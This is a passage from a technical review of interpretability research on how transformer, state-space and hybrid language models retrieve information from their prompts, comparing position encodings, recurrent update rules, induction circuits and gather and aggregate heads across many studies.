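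*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Shi, Yin and Li, 2026) provides direct evidence that long-range rotation ties a model to its training length. Shi and colleagues trained full-attention models of 380 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. Some pairs that take about 2,600 to 3,500 tokens to turn once had an unusually strong influence on where heads attended. In another training run, Shi and colleagues left these pairs and all slower ones unrotated. Accuracy on 4,096-token texts rose from 0.2% to 98.2% on the easiest needle test and from 2.8% to 26.6% on the hardest, but the model still failed at some intermediate lengths.

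### Three ways to find the right box

To answer a question about a list, a model has to connect the item in the question with the item that goes with it. Interpretability researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways models retrieve a bound item. In positional retrieval, the model locates the relevant entry in the list and retrieves the answer from that position. In lexical retrieval, it searches for the answer that carries a label for the item in the question. In reflexive retrieval, it follows a pointer to the answer itself.

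Lexical retrieval is close to what an induction head does, because a label on one token has to match a later query. Lexical retrieval can't work when the answer comes before the item named in the question. Suppose a prompt says "The ball is in box Q" and then asks what box Q contains. The vector at "ball" can't include a label for Q, because attention only reads backwards and Q comes later. But the vector at Q can store a pointer to "ball", which the last token of the prompt retrieves and uses to find the word.

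Activation patching can tell the three apart. Their Boxes task supplies a convenient pair of prompts, each with four objects in four boxes:

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle in C | bottle in Q |
| 2 | pen in A | ball in A |
| 3 | ball in Q | pen in C |
| 4 | rock in N | rock in N |
| Object in the question | rock | pen |
| Correct answer | N | C |

The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but hasn't yet fetched the answer. The rest of the first run continues as usual, with the first prompt's list still in place. The new answer then depends on what the copied vector contained:

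- If it contained "third in the list", the model answers Q, the third box in the first prompt. That is positional retrieval.
- If it contained "the box with the pen", the model answers A, where the first prompt put the pen. That is lexical retrieval.
- If it contained a pointer to box C, the model answers C. That is reflexive retrieval.
- If the model still answers N, the patch had no effect.

In the third outcome, the patch might have copied the finished answer rather than a pointer, because C is also the second prompt's correct answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with second prompts whose answer was missing from the first. The models did not produce the missing answer, as expected if the patch carried a pointer that had nothing to find. They did produce it when the patch came one layer later, so they were able to give an answer that was absent from the first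 prompt.

On lists of 20 entries, positional retrieval dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the position signal spread across neighbouring entries, and the models relied more on lexical or reflexive retrieval. This pattern held in nine models from 2B to 72B parameters, all of which use RoPE in every layer.

### Twenty-two models compared

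Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of patching on models whose layers encode position differently. They tested 22 instruction-tuned models on 29 binding tasks, with 20 entries in each list and 1,000 prompt pairs per task. Thirteen models use RoPE uniformly, and nine vary the encoding by layer. For each model they pooled the results and computed

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

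where $P$, $L$ and $R$ count the positional, lexical and reflexive answers. A higher ratio means that the model relies more on position.

| Family | Position encoding | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (4 models) | RoPE in every layer | 0.82–1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (2) | RoPE in every layer | 0.59–1.05 |
| Gemma 2 (3) | RoPE in every layer, half of them local | 0.65–0.98 |
| Qwen3 (4) | RoPE in every layer | 0.72–0.92 |
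| Command R7B | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global ones | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | RoPE in three layers of four, NoPE in the fourth | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 (3) | RoPE with base 10,000 in local layers and 1,000,000 in global ones | 0.34–0.48 |
| Gemma 4 (4) | RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global ones | 0.28–0.38 |

Every uniform-RoPE model scored at least 0.59, and every model that varies the encoding scored at most 0.53. Positional retrieval was also the most common of the three in every uniform model and in none of the others.

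Gemma 2 and SmolLM3 are the most informative cases. Gemma 2 uses sliding windows in half its layers but the same RoPE in all of them, and it behaves like the other models with uniform position encoding. SmolLM3 has no sliding windows but drops RoPE in every fourth layer, and it behaves like the models whose encoding differs by layer. Both cases suggest that the encoding matters more than the windows.

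The clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The two models nearest the boundary, Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B, differ by only 0.06, and the groups overlap on some individual tasks. Seven of the nine models with varied encoding are Gemmas, so other choices by the same developer could contribute to the difference. The ratio also leaves out answers that fit none of the three mechanisms and cases where the patch had no effect, as happened on 40% of the prompts in Gemma 4 12B.

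Enouen and Galhotra's search for the right patching layer also provides evidence on where matching happens. In every model that mixes local and global layers and gives them different position encodings, the last layer before the answer arrived was global. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, patching first had an effect at global layer 19, lexical answers became much more common at global layer 24, and the finished answer was in place just after global layer 29.

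This result bears directly on the short-prompt problem that limits the Gemma 2 survey. A list of 20 objects and boxes probably takes fewer than 200 tokens, so the local layers of this Gemma 4 model could have read all of it within their 512-token window, but the model still used its global layers. Global layers are a minority in all these models, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. The evidence is still about layers, and the individual heads have not been identified.

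### A controlled test at 665 million parameters

To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra turned to matched models from Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, who built them to study how long-range retrieval develops in training. Each has 665 million parameters and 30 layers. One has full attention with RoPE throughout. The other two alternate full attention with 128-token sliding windows, and one of these drops RoPE from its global layers. After 100 billion tokens of training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the Boxes task gave these results:

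| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 24.1% | 0.30 |
| Sliding windows, RoPE everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 31.9% | 0.40 |
| Sliding windows, NoPE in global layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 20.0% | 0.14 |

Using sliding windows alone did not make the model rely less on positional retrieval. Also removing RoPE from the global layers cut the ratio to less than half of the full-attention model's. After further training on 32,000-token texts, the ratios were 0.26 and 0.27 for the two models that kept RoPE in their global layers, and 0.13 for the model that did not.

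These ratios can be compared within the table, but not with those of the 22 larger models. The full-attention model here scores 0.30, which would put it among the Gemma 4 models on the pooled scale even though it uses RoPE uniformly. Enouen and Galhotra used only the Boxes task, which on its own strongly favours lexical retrieval, because these small models fail at most of the other tasks.

That comparison is the best evidence that position encoding causes the shift, but it uses only one training run per design. It also tests a stronger change than the one in Gemma 3, whose global layers keep RoPE and only raise the base, so it can't show that the higher base is what made Gemma 3 less positional.

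A probe suggests why the shift occurs. Enouen and Galhotra trained a linear classifier to predict an entry's place in the list, from 1 to 20, from the residual stream at its box letter. Its accuracy was 94.8% in the full-attention model, 91.6% with sliding windows and RoPE everywhere, and 82.7% with NoPE in the global layers. Guessing would give 5%, so the NoPE design still represents order fairly well. A second probe, for the object in the box, was about 99% accurate in all three models. If a model stores an entry's place less reliably, training may favour matching on content instead, but nobody has yet shown that restoring the lost precision would bring positional retrieval back.

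### How a NoPE layer can still tell near from far

It may seem odd that a global layer without position encoding has any sense of order. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, trace it to the local layers underneath. A local layer writes into each position a weighted average of the tokens in its window, and nearby positions have overlapping windows. In the simplest case, with even attention weights and unrelated tokens, the cosine similarity between two outputs $d$ positions apart is about

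$$c(d) \approx \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

for a window of $w$ tokens. With a window of 128, outputs next to each other share 127 of their 128 ingredients, outputs 64 apart share half, and outputs 128 apart share none. The similarity is therefore a rough measure of distance, and it doesn't weaken as the text gets longer. Full attention without position encoding also produces some overlap, but the signal washes out. At position 1,000, the averages at two positions ten tokens apart share 99% of their ingredients.

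A NoPE head can use this measure if its query and key matrices give higher scores to similar vectors. The head will then favour recent tokens even though its attention formula has no distance term. Newly initialised matrices don't favour similar vectors on average, so training has to create this preference.

Dawes and colleagues tested this account on models of 120 and 350 million parameters that alternate local and NoPE layers, with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They measured how similarity in the residual stream falls with distance, up to 4,096 tokens, using 184,320 pairs of positions for each distance. Nearby vectors were more alike even before training, and the effect grew with training and depth and was stronger for shorter windows. Scores in the NoPE layers were almost flat at the start, but became higher for recent tokens early in training. The basic pattern also appeared on random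 tokens, so it doesn't come only from neighbouring words having related meanings.

The most suggestive result came from models with no RoPE in their local layers either. These models depended entirely on the overlap for position, and training broke down when their windows were large. This is consistent with a wide window making the position signal too weak to use, but doesn't prove it, because changing the window affects more than that signal.

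Overlap gives much cruder information than RoPE. By the simple formula, with a 128-token window, the similarity falls by less than 0.01 between one token back and two tokens back. A NoPE head would have trouble identifying the preceding token from such a small difference, although trained local heads may produce a sharper signal. Overlap also indicates how far away a token is, not its absolute position in the text. Dawes and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could recover a token's absolute position from models with NoPE in every layer but not from hybrids. This fits the drop in the list-order probe, since knowing that an entry is fairly recent isn't enough to tell whether it is eleventh or twelfth.

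### Better at collecting items, worse at telling keys apart

Using NoPE in the global layers appears to clearly improve results on long-context benchmarks. Qiao and colleagues found that it helps long-context performance with almost no loss on short texts. Liu and colleagues removed position encoding from the full-attention layers of their hybrids and found gains both within and beyond the training length. Enouen and Galhotra retested the three 665M designs on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tests, and then added a test of their own. The scores below are for 16,000-token texts.

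| Test | Full attention, RoPE | Windows, RoPE everywhere | Windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER average | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return several values stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Question answering | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Pick one key of four, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Pick one key of four, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
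| Pick one key of four, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

The last three rows come from the added test, which places four numbers in a long text, each under a key of four hyphenated words, and requires the model to return one of the numbers. All four keys can share some words. The NoPE design scored 8.8 points below full attention when the keys shared no words and 27.2 points below when they shared two. The designs ranked in the same order with 32,000-token texts, though the NoPE design's lead on returning several items was smaller.

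Enouen and Galhotra interpret this as a consequence of the shift towards matching on content, which makes similar keys easier to confuse. That is plausible, but they measured retrieval mechanisms on the Boxes task and errors on a different one, so the link is a correlation across three models. The design with sliding windows and RoPE everywhere complicates this interpretation, because it also did worse than full attention on similar keys but had not shifted away from positional retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, about half of its errors were answers that matched none of the four numbers, mostly repetitive text, which suggests a different kind of failure. The other two designs both usually returned the number stored under a wrong key, so the type of error doesn't distinguish them. One of RULER's harder tests with competing keys was also among those where the NoPE design gained the most, so the loss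 may be specific to certain kinds of competition.

Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest a related explanation at the level of heads. In models of 376 and 776 million parameters, they mixed RoPE and NoPE heads in equal numbers within each layer. The hidden item was more often among the 64 tokens attended to most by NoPE heads than by RoPE heads, but the NoPE heads also spread their attention more widely. Broad attention should be enough to gather several relevant items but less useful for rejecting a near-duplicate. Adding random noise to the RoPE heads hurt long-context tasks more than adding the same noise to the NoPE heads, so these tasks don't depend only on the heads that reach the target. The noise test doesn't show what the RoPE heads contribute, but they could write the labels that the NoPE heads match.

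### Hybrids with recurrent layers follow a different pattern

Enouen and Galhotra also ran all 29 tasks on three models with recurrent layers. Qwen3.5 4B, which uses p-RoPE in its full-attention layers, had a positional ratio of 0.72, well inside the range of the uniform-RoPE models. RecurrentGemma 2B, which combines recurrent layers with local attention, had a ratio of 0.59, and Granite 4.0-H 1B had a ratio of 0.60.

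Surprisingly, Granite relies on position more than any of the nine models with varied encoding, even though its attention layers use NoPE. NoPE in the attention layers therefore doesn't reliably produce a low ratio. Granite's Mamba-2 layers might supply a better position signal than a sliding window does, because their state can carry information from any distance. Dawes and colleagues found that Kimi Delta Attention, another recurrent design, creates the same preference for recent tokens in the NoPE layers above it. In their simplified model, the similarity between outputs falls off as $\lambda^d$ with no sharp cutoff, where $\lambda$ is the share of the state that survives each step. They did not test Mamba-2 or measure list order in these models.

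The ratio describes only part of what RecurrentGemma and Granite do, because nearly half of their answers after patching fit none of the three mechanisms. Reflexive retrieval accounted for less than 10% of the answers that did fit one, the lowest share of any model in the study. Small size could partly explain the answers that fit none, since 43% of answers from Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary full-attention model, also fit none. But RecurrentGemma and Granite might also retrieve bound items in a way the patching test, designed around full-attention Transformers, can't identify.

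## How recurrent layers match and copy without attention

The recurrent layers in most current hybrids can match a token with an earlier one, even though they keep no list of past tokens to search. Like attention layers, they compute a query, a key and a value for every token, or close equivalents. They add the keys and values into one matrix, the state, and multiply that matrix by the query to look something up.

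### What each update rule writes

Let $S_t$ be the state after token $t$. To read from it, the layer computes $o_t = S_t q_t$. The designs differ in how they write. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, put the main ones in a common notation:

$$\text{Linear attention:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{Mamba-2:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

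The term $v_t k_t^\top$ stores the value under the key. Multiplying this matrix by the key gives back the value if the key has length 1, and multiplying it by any vector at right angles to the key gives zero.

The layer computes the decay $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token and multiplies the whole state by it. A value near 0 clears the state, for instance when the text changes topic. The bracket in Gated DeltaNet erases only what the state holds under the current key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it to replace. With $\alpha_t = 1$, the rule is the same as in DeltaNet, the older version without decay.

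If $\tilde{S}_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$ is the state after the decay, the Gated DeltaNet rule is equivalent to

$$S_t = \tilde{S}_t + \beta_t\left(v_t - \tilde{S}_t k_t\right) k_t^\top$$

In this form, the layer first looks up the new key in the decayed state, then stores only the difference between the result and the new value. This update is called the delta rule, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that it amounts to a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the lookup.

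### Two pairs in a two-by-two state

Suppose a layer stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 2) under the key (0, 1). Linear attention gives the state

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the first key returns (3, 1), exactly what the layer stored.

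If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1, but its dot product with the first key is 0.6. Reading with the first key now returns (3.6, 2.2), which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the second value. Under the delta rule, the layer would read with the second key before writing and get (1.8, 0.6). It would then subtract this from the second value, (1, 2), and write only the difference, (−0.8, 1.4). The table compares the rules, with $\beta = 1$ and, where there is decay, $\alpha = 0.5$ at the second write.

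| Rule | Reading with the first key (correct: 3, 1) | Reading with the second key (correct: 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3.6, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.1, 1.7 | 1.9, 2.3 |
| DeltaNet | 2.52, 1.84 | 1, 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.56, 1.52 | 1, 2 |

Decay reduces interference with the newer pair by weakening the older one. The delta rule stores the newest pair exactly but still introduces an error in the older one. In this example the error is smaller than with linear attention, though it would be larger if the two values pointed in opposite directions. If the text then kept alternating between the two pairs, each further DeltaNet write would cut the error to 60% of its size.

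*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that storage without interference requires keys at right angles to one another, and keys with $d$ numbers allow at most $d$ such keys. A head with 128-number keys would far exceed this limit after 4,000 tokens. If its keys pointed in random directions, two of them would typically overlap by only about 0.09, but 3,999 unrelated values, each weighted by about that much, would add up to a vector about 5.6 times as long as the value being retrieved. Softmax attention suppresses weak matches exponentially, whereas a recurrent layer has to limit the noise by forgetting, overwriting or barely storing most tokens.

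Yang and colleagues tested how well these update rules retrieve information in recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved a simple passkey 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, scores were low even at 4,000 tokens: 22.4% for DeltaNet, 27.6% for Gated DeltaNet and 4.6% for Mamba-2. The delta rule helped in both tests but didn't make retrieval reliable.

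### Attention matrices that the layer never computes

Writing out the sum inside the state turns the output into a weighted sum of past values, $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$. For Mamba-2 the weights are

$$a_{ti} = \left(\alpha_{i+1}\,\alpha_{i+2}\cdots\alpha_t\right)\left(k_i \cdot q_t\right)$$

Linear attention has the same weights without the decay. Apart from the missing softmax, this has the form of an ordinary attention head. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, developed the correspondence into a general theory linking state-space layers to attention. Gated DeltaNet has implied weights too, but they also depend on the keys in between:

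$$a_{ti} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top \left[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top\right)\right] q_t$$

In the example with overlapping keys, a query equal to the second key gives the two values weights of 0.6 and 1 under linear attention, and 0 and 1 under DeltaNet. DeltaNet's overwriting appears in the matrix as a lower weight on the older token.

Researchers can compute an attention matrix for a recurrent layer that never forms one, and look for heads in it. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) did this for the original Mamba. The matrices of a 130M Mamba looked broadly like those of Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same data. In both models, the links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers.

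The matrix also allows ablation. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set chosen entries to zero in windows of nine layers while models completed 672 factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking information from the subject's tokens to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in both generations of Mamba, as it does in GPT-2. Blocking information from the first token of the text to the last token mattered a lot in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models. These sentences test facts stored in the weights, so the result concerns how information moves between tokens rather than how a model looks something up in its prompt.

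This matrix view is algebraically exact, but it can mislead. The weights don't sum to one and can be negative, so two large entries may cancel. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values rescaled to a fixed range, which hides the signs and overall size. They note that some columns look busy in the plots but have little activity. The original Mamba also has a separate matrix for each channel, and it typically has about a hundred times as many channels as a Transformer has heads, so a few matrices may score high on an induction test by chance.

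Another problem is that most of these layers mix neighbouring tokens before they compute the key and value, so column $i$ doesn't stand for token $i$ alone, and deleting it leaves traces of that token in the next few columns. Many layers also multiply the output by a gate, which the matrix leaves out, so a large weight may have little effect on the model. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading its own entry in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before, and they could not explain why.

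### How a short convolution replaces the previous-token head

The short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens. In Mamba, it computes each output coordinate by taking a weighted sum of that coordinate at the current token and the three before it, then applying a simple nonlinear function. If some coordinates give most of their weight to the current token and others to the preceding one, the resulting vector contains enough information to identify both. The layer can then compute its key from the preceding token, and its value and query from the current one.

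For the string A B C A, the layer would store the following:

| Position | Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | A |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | A |

At position 4 the query is A, so the state returns B. The convolution does the previous-token head's job, so one recurrent layer can do what otherwise takes two attention layers. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) cites Olsson and colleagues' finding that a single attention layer can also learn induction if it has a convolution two tokens long.

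Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found a circuit of this kind in Mamba-130M, a released model with 24 layers. They used random strings containing a pair of tokens A B and then a second A, 8 to 128 tokens after the first. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run where B was a different token. Replacing layer 17's state just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The only other layer with a consistent effect was layer 20, where the effect was at most 2.

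In layer 17, the information entered the state one token late. Replacing the convolution's output at B had almost no effect, but replacing it at the next token lowered the logit by 9 to 17. The convolution spans four tokens, so it can still combine A and B at that position. Wang and colleagues don't know why this delay occurs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports the same delay in a task about people's names. Ablating separate parts of the convolution in layer 39 showed that the delay comes from the part that reads the preceding token.

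This delay matters for induction scores computed from the implied matrix. The standard score measures the weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence. In Mamba-130M the weight should fall one position later, so an unadjusted score could miss the circuit.

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of model represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret, on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best match in Mamba, and 0.76 with their best match in another Pythia trained from a different random seed. The gap is very small, but the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. Two models can also share a feature but compute it differently, so the patching results are better evidence about the circuit.

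### Seven architectures on associative recall

Arora and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of architectures on associative recall. In this task, the prompt is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model must produce that key's value. After A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the answer is 3. Their prompts had 32 pairs, drawn from 8,192 possible symbols. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures on about 100,000 examples each, at five widths and several learning rates.

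To find out how each model solved the task, they replaced the relevant key in the list with another symbol, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value recovers the right answer, the first layer must have copied the key's identity there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring it at the final query recovers the right answer, the first layer has already retrieved that answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models.

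| Architecture | Normal prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based (short convolutions, then linear attention) | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena (long convolutions) | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv (convolutions only) | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
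| H3 (an early state-space design) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use the familiar two-layer circuit, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the whole task in the first layer. Consistent with this, one-layer Mamba reached 96.3% accuracy in a separate test, slightly more than the two-layer version, while one-layer attention failed.

Patching between layers can't separate two steps that happen inside one layer, which is why Mamba at first seemed not to use induction. Arora and colleagues therefore also patched the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten trained Mambas that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity to the next key in the list, so C and its value 3 came together at F. The pretrained Mamba-130M has the same one-token delay. In the tenth, the convolution moved the key to its value, as attention does. In all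 ten, the convolution associates the key with its value and the state later retrieves the answer, which Arora and colleagues count as induction.

Results from varying the convolution's length support this account. Mamba learned the task with a convolution of two, three or four tokens, but failed almost completely with no convolution or with a length of one, which doesn't mix information between tokens.

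In another ablation, removing position embeddings cut the attention model's accuracy from 100% to 5.6%, whereas the recurrent models generally did better without them. A recurrent layer already gets order information from reading left to right. The result is relevant to hybrids whose attention layers have no position encoding.

### Induction without the convolution

In associative recall, each value comes directly after its key, so a short convolution is well suited to the task. Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task, associative treecall, in which related symbols can be any distance apart. A random grammar generates each text as a tree, and the model must name the parent of a given symbol. For example, a rule may produce four symbols followed by their common parent, and any of the four may first expand into a longer string.

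Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task, again relying mostly on a single layer. Removing its convolution had a different effect this time. The widest Mamba still scored 93.4%, and restoring the lost information at the value now reversed most of the damage. Without the convolution, Mamba had learned an attention-like circuit in which one layer labels the value and the next retrieves it. The first layer's state must have done the labelling, since nothing else in that layer moves information between tokens.

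Recurrent layers can therefore learn both steps of induction without attention or a convolution, but it isn't clear that the tree structure made this possible. The second task used only 20 symbols instead of 8,192, which may have made labels easier to learn and store. Its answers can also be partly guessed, because the grammar makes some pairings more common than others. One-layer attention failed at associative recall but reached 74.7% on this second task.

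These were small models on artificial tasks, and they didn't include Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layers in most of the hybrids covered here. Arora and colleagues suggest that the circuit they found without convolutions may explain induction-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural text, which also retrieve in two stages. In a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, a recurrent layer might do only part of the retrieval and leave the matching to attention.

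### Why a fixed-size state cannot copy everything

However a recurrent layer finds the right item, it can only return what its state still holds. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a simple counting proof. Suppose a model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ and must then repeat it. Once it has read the string, its output depends only on its state. Two strings that lead to the same state therefore produce the same output, which can be correct for at most one of them. If there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states and $D^L$ equally likely strings, then

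$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L} = 2^{\,b - L\log_2 D}$$

where $b$ is the size of the state in bits. The state must grow in proportion to the string, and each missing bit halves the best possible accuracy.

The proof holds for any update rule and any number of parameters. It also covers hybrids of recurrent and sliding-window layers, such as RecurrentGemma, because a sliding window's memory is also fixed in size. It doesn't apply to a hybrid with even one full-attention layer, because that layer's cache grows with the text. Ordinary prose is easier to store than random tokens, because a model can predict much of it.

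In practice the bound is very loose. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the states of modern models are thousands of times larger. But a model doesn't necessarily learn to use that capacity. In their experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as Transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba models trained on strings of up to 50 letters failed on strings only slightly longer.

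The gap also appeared in pretrained models. A Pythia Transformer with 410 million parameters was better at looking up numbers in a phone book with at least 70 entries than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than Pythia models of the same size, so this weakness did not show up in their perplexity.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short sequence in a string and output what came after it. On strings longer than those in training, Mamba did perfectly when the short sequence was given before the string but poorly when it was given after. This suggests that retrieval is hard for a recurrent layer when the query comes last, because the state has to keep everything that might turn out to matter. If the query comes first, the state needs to hold only the query and the answer.

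### Retrieval in linear models of up to 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to test whether newer update rules and more training close this gap. Most were trained on a trillion tokens. The models included ordinary Transformers and three recurrent designs: Mamba-2, an improved Gated DeltaNet, and an improved gated linear attention, which gives each dimension of the key its own decay but has no delta rule. At each parameter count, the three recurrent designs had states of the same size and were trained on the same data in the same order.

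Some versions also had Canon layers, which are short convolutions in places where most designs have none. They add a weighted sum of the current token's vector and the three before it at several places in every layer. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points on an average of 13 standard benchmarks, but the two were within 0.3 points at every size when both had them. Much of the delta rule's apparent advantage may therefore have come from better mixing of neighbouring tokens, although Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on the knowledge test MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

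In a very simple retrieval test, the prompt stated the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, and then asked for the first person's birth year. With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the 8B recurrent models scored 94.9% to 98.2% and the worst 1.3B recurrent model scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8B recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both 8B Transformers stayed above 97%.

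The delta rule gave no consistent advantage here either. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of extra text, Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% at the three sizes, and gated linear attention scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%.

Limited state size almost certainly isn't the cause. The 8B recurrent models hold about 33.5 million numbers in their states, which at 16 bits each would be enough for some 34 million random tokens by the counting used in the copying proof. Allen-Zhu argues that the models learn too slowly to keep the right facts while other text passes through, because the question comes only at the end. This fits Jelassi and colleagues' result on putting the question first. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would solve the problem.

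The usual needle tests can hide this weakness. The 8B Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models scored 100% on the easiest one at 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. The needle in that test is an odd sentence about a "magic number", which gives a recurrent layer a strong cue to store it, whereas a birth year looks like the rest of the text. A hybrid's success on such a needle is therefore weak evidence that its attention layers retrieved it. Allen-Zhu predicts that hybrids will need attention to recall ordinary facts from more than a few hundred tokens back, and outlines an experiment to test this.

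## Gather and aggregate heads in Transformers, state-space models and Zamba2

If recurrent layers lose track of ordinary facts after a few hundred tokens, a hybrid's few attention layers should do much of its retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, tested this on a released hybrid, Zamba2-7B. They first studied how a Transformer and two pure state-space models retrieve information, and found the same two steps in all three. A gather head summarizes each segment of the text in one token. An aggregate head in a later layer then picks out the summary the model needs.

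### A multiple-choice question in two steps

MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, prints four options and asks for the letter of the right one. One question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers these options:

- A. WPA
- B. Access Point
- C. WAP
- D. Access Port

The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model should output B. To do this, it has to both recall the fact and find the letter next to "Access Point" in the prompt.

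In Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer with 32 layers, the gather head is L16H22 (layer 16, head 22). At the newline that ends each option, it attends to that option's tokens and adds information from them to the newline's vector. The vector at the newline after option B then contains information about both the letter and "Access Point". One layer later, the aggregate head L17H24 attends from the end of the prompt to the four newlines and puts most of its weight on the one after the correct option.

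If $n_s$ is the position of the newline that ends option $s$, and $T$ is the last position in the prompt, the two steps are

$$h'_{n_s} = h_{n_s} + W_O^{G} \sum_{j \in s} a_{n_s j}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_T = W_O^{A} \sum_{s} b_s\, W_V^{A}\, h'_{n_s}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the attention weights of the gather head and the aggregate head. The formula leaves out everything else that writes to the newline in between. When $b_s$ is close to 1 for option B, the output is almost a copy of what the aggregate head reads from B's summary, including the letter. The head can only favour B's newline if earlier computation has marked that option as correct, so the relevant knowledge has to be available before layer 17 computes its attention weights.

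Lieberum and colleagues described such a pair of heads in 2023 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Transformer. Bick and colleagues extended the account to other tasks and to state-space models. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports Transformer heads with similar attention patterns, but presents their role as a hypothesis.

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues would miss the aggregate head on a question like this one, because the head attends to a newline and the model outputs a letter.

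### Removing one head of the pair

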